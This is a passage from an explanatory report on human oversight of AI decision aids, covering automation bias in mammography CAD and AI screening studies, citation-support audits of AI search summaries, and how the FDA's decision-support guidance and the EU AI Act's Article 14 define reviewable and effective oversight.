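| With CAD | 248 of 589 (42%) | 405 of 1,691 (24%) | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) helped radiologists find more cancers, but almost entirely by leading them to recall more women. This can be worthwhile, since a missed cancer is usually more harmful than an unnecessary recall. But radiologists could have gotten much the same result without software by lowering their own threshold for recall.

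The marks carried little information. CAD marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases, but it also marked something in 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, CAD would, at the same rate, mark the mammograms of about 816 of the 995 women without cancer.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammogram reading with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine US screening. They studied about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 without it between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to identify who developed cancer within a year. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91% of healthy women either way. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, uncertainty range 0.29 to 0.97).

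Because that last comparison uses the same radiologists, differences between radiologists can't explain the result. But the clinics and patients may have differed, and the wide range means that the true harm could be small. The data are consistent with radiologists relying too much on the absence of CAD marks, but they can't prove it, because the researchers didn't analyze what CAD had marked in each case.

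### Current screening systems

Newer systems are far more accurate and do more than place marks. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening by two radiologists. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. The trial is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how much the marks contributed.

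Germany's PRAIM study followed about 463,000 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use the software. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

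An alert that appears after the radiologist's decision can't distract from the first search, but radiologists could search less carefully if they come to expect the software to catch what they miss. The software also labeled many mammograms as normal before anyone read them. The researchers didn't yet have data on cancers that appeared between screenings, so they couldn't count how many cancers radiologists missed after seeing a "normal" label.

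### Whether citations support the text

In AI search, researchers can check the evidence even when users don't. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, made an early measurement with human raters, who read answers from four products and the pages they cited. They used two measures:

- citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support
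- citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Average recall was 51.5%, so about half of the statements lacked full support. Average precision was 74.5%, ranging from 63.6% to 89.5% between products.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited the summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. It split 7,491 of them into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. The model rated 89.0% of the claims consistent with the pages. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, and for most of the remaining claims, the pages either contradicted the claim or didn't address it. The model's verdict matched the final human label on 98 of 100 claims.

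Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support for health answers. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 realistic health questions to Google, which returned an overview for 96.4% of them. After correcting for errors in their automatic checker, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

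In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but that advice was not on any of the cited pages.

The two audits used different questions and methods, so they don't show that citations got worse during 2026. Agnoli and colleagues' questions averaged 44 words and often included personal details, which a general health page may not address. Their checker was also fairly strict. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the humans thought the page supported the statement. The 56.7% figure is a rough estimate because its correction depends on this small sample.

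Overviews also lacked citations more often where a mistake could do more harm. Of the overviews for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classified as high-risk, 17.6% had no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

A user who finds an overview's statement on the cited page still can't be sure that it is good advice. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them. A page can be wrong, or an accurate summary of it can leave out a symptom that should send someone to hospital.

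Some cited pages are poor evidence. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of citation audits, describes one in which 71.4–86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a detection program classed about 16% of pages cited by four AI search engines as AI-generated. Such a page might be accurate, but if it repeats another model's mistake, it will appear to confirm the answer independently.

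### Sources that people don't open

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) has the best data on what users do with these links. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
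| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which pages the summaries cited, but recorded only the first three links in each, so it would have counted a click on a fourth link as a visit to another site. Even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be only a few percent.

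The other two rows don't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Google showed summaries more often for full questions, and many of those need only a short answer, such as a film's release date, for which someone can reasonably skip the source. Pew also didn't know which summaries were wrong or which users had reason to doubt them.

A source can help users verify an answer only if they read it. An unopened link looks much the same beside a right answer as beside a wrong one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source accepted about 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers than people who didn't. Even if opening the source caused the whole difference, a 1% opening rate would prevent only about 1.3 acceptances per 1,000 wrong answers. That benefit would disappear if the links made everyone else accept about 0.13 percentage points more wrong answers.

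It is less certain whether unopened links increase over-reliance. In the same experiment, people who had links but opened none accepted more right answers than people without links, but no more wrong ones. This comparison can't settle the question because the people in the first group chose not to click.

People don't reliably report how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify citations produced by AI, but 42% said they copy formatted references without checking them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers.

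### The US rule on independent review

US law excludes some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains the four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
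4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes CAD, heatmaps on chest X-rays and skin-cancer classifiers, so even a clear highlight doesn't exempt these systems from device regulation. The fourth condition therefore matters mainly for software that works with text and test results.

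To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and sources, describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and show relevant facts about the patient. In one of its examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure. The software names the guideline the list is based on, shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record.

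Reporting missing information is useful because highlights on the available text wouldn't show what is absent. But it works only for information the software checks for. If the software processed a sentence about numb feet but didn't use it, the sentence wouldn't appear as missing.

The FDA says that urgency makes automation bias worse, so software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth condition. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A doctor who has to approve 40 routine recommendations in a morning may have as little time for each one as a doctor in an emergency.

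These recommendations concern what clinicians can review, not whether their review catches errors. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. A usability test might show that clinicians can find and understand the guideline. To show that they can catch errors, it would also have to include wrong recommendations from the system and count how many the clinicians accept.

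Background information about a system's performance may also be hard to apply. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer after learning CAD's finding and its false alarm rate. They took the rate into account when CAD had found cancer but not when it had found none, although the rate is still relevant then, if less important.

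The FDA also says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If that recommendation is wrong, the doctor sees it with its supporting evidence and no alternative that might raise doubts.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the human oversight duty. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

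- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- intervene or stop the system

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. No other part of the article requires a specific check on an individual output.

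The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

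The duty could also become narrower for medical devices. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new law allows limits on the AI Act where a sector's own rules already contain similar requirements.

Article 14 aims for effective oversight but sets no threshold for how effective it must be. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has learned about over-reliance and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

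The checklist costs little, but an organization could complete it without preventing any errors. Testing measures whether errors are prevented, but it requires expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace or to an updated system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using tests where a checklist leaves doubts. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

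A duty to keep people aware of automation bias does not ensure that they resist it. Participants in Lamm and colleagues' study knew that the system was wrong about half the time but still accepted at least half of its wrong answers. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about CAD's drawbacks made no difference in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with instructions reduced over-reliance in later ones. Either message would satisfy a checklist that required only a warning.

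The next table compares what each requirement asks for with a result that would show reviewers catching errors.

| Requirement | What would satisfy a checklist | What would show that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation | Clear descriptions of sources, inputs and testing | Clinicians accept fewer wrong recommendations with this information than without it, and about as many right ones |
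| FDA: no time-critical uses | A statement of intended use | Clinicians take long enough to read the evidence in ordinary work |
| Article 14: awareness of automation bias | Training or a warning | Over-reliance falls after training, with little rise in under-reliance |
| Article 14: correct interpretation | A manual or an explanation tool | Reviewers get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones |
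| Article 14: power to override | An override button | Reviewers use it mostly on wrong outputs |

### What routine data can't separate

A hospital can't fill in the last column just from its records of how often reviewers accept predictions. If 90 of 100 proposed codes are right and a coder accepts 86, the coder might have accepted 81 right codes and five wrong ones, or 85 right codes and one wrong one. The software's log would look the same in both cases. Someone has to find out which predictions were wrong, and errors that reviewers accept often stay hidden. Breast screening is unusual because registries eventually reveal many of the missed cancers.

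Routine data also can't easily separate the effect of a highlight from that of the prediction, because reviewers normally see both. On a mammogram, a single mark flags a possible cancer and shows where it is. Comparing clinics with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) measures the combined effect of the prediction and the highlight, along with any differences in staff, equipment and patients.

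*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined 315 cancer cases and 861 randomly selected normal cases that readers had reread with CAD. Readers recalled women more often when CAD had marked something, whether or not the women had cancer. Among the normal cases, they were also more likely to recall women whose mammograms had larger marks. The marks may have persuaded the readers, or the software and the readers may have reacted to the same suspicious-looking tissue.

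A hospital could separate these effects by hiding the highlights on a random sample of cases while still showing the predictions. A second reviewer, who hadn't seen the prediction or the first decision, could then check a random sample of the accepted cases from each group. For mammograms, the hospital could show some radiologists only a whole-image score and others the same score with marks.
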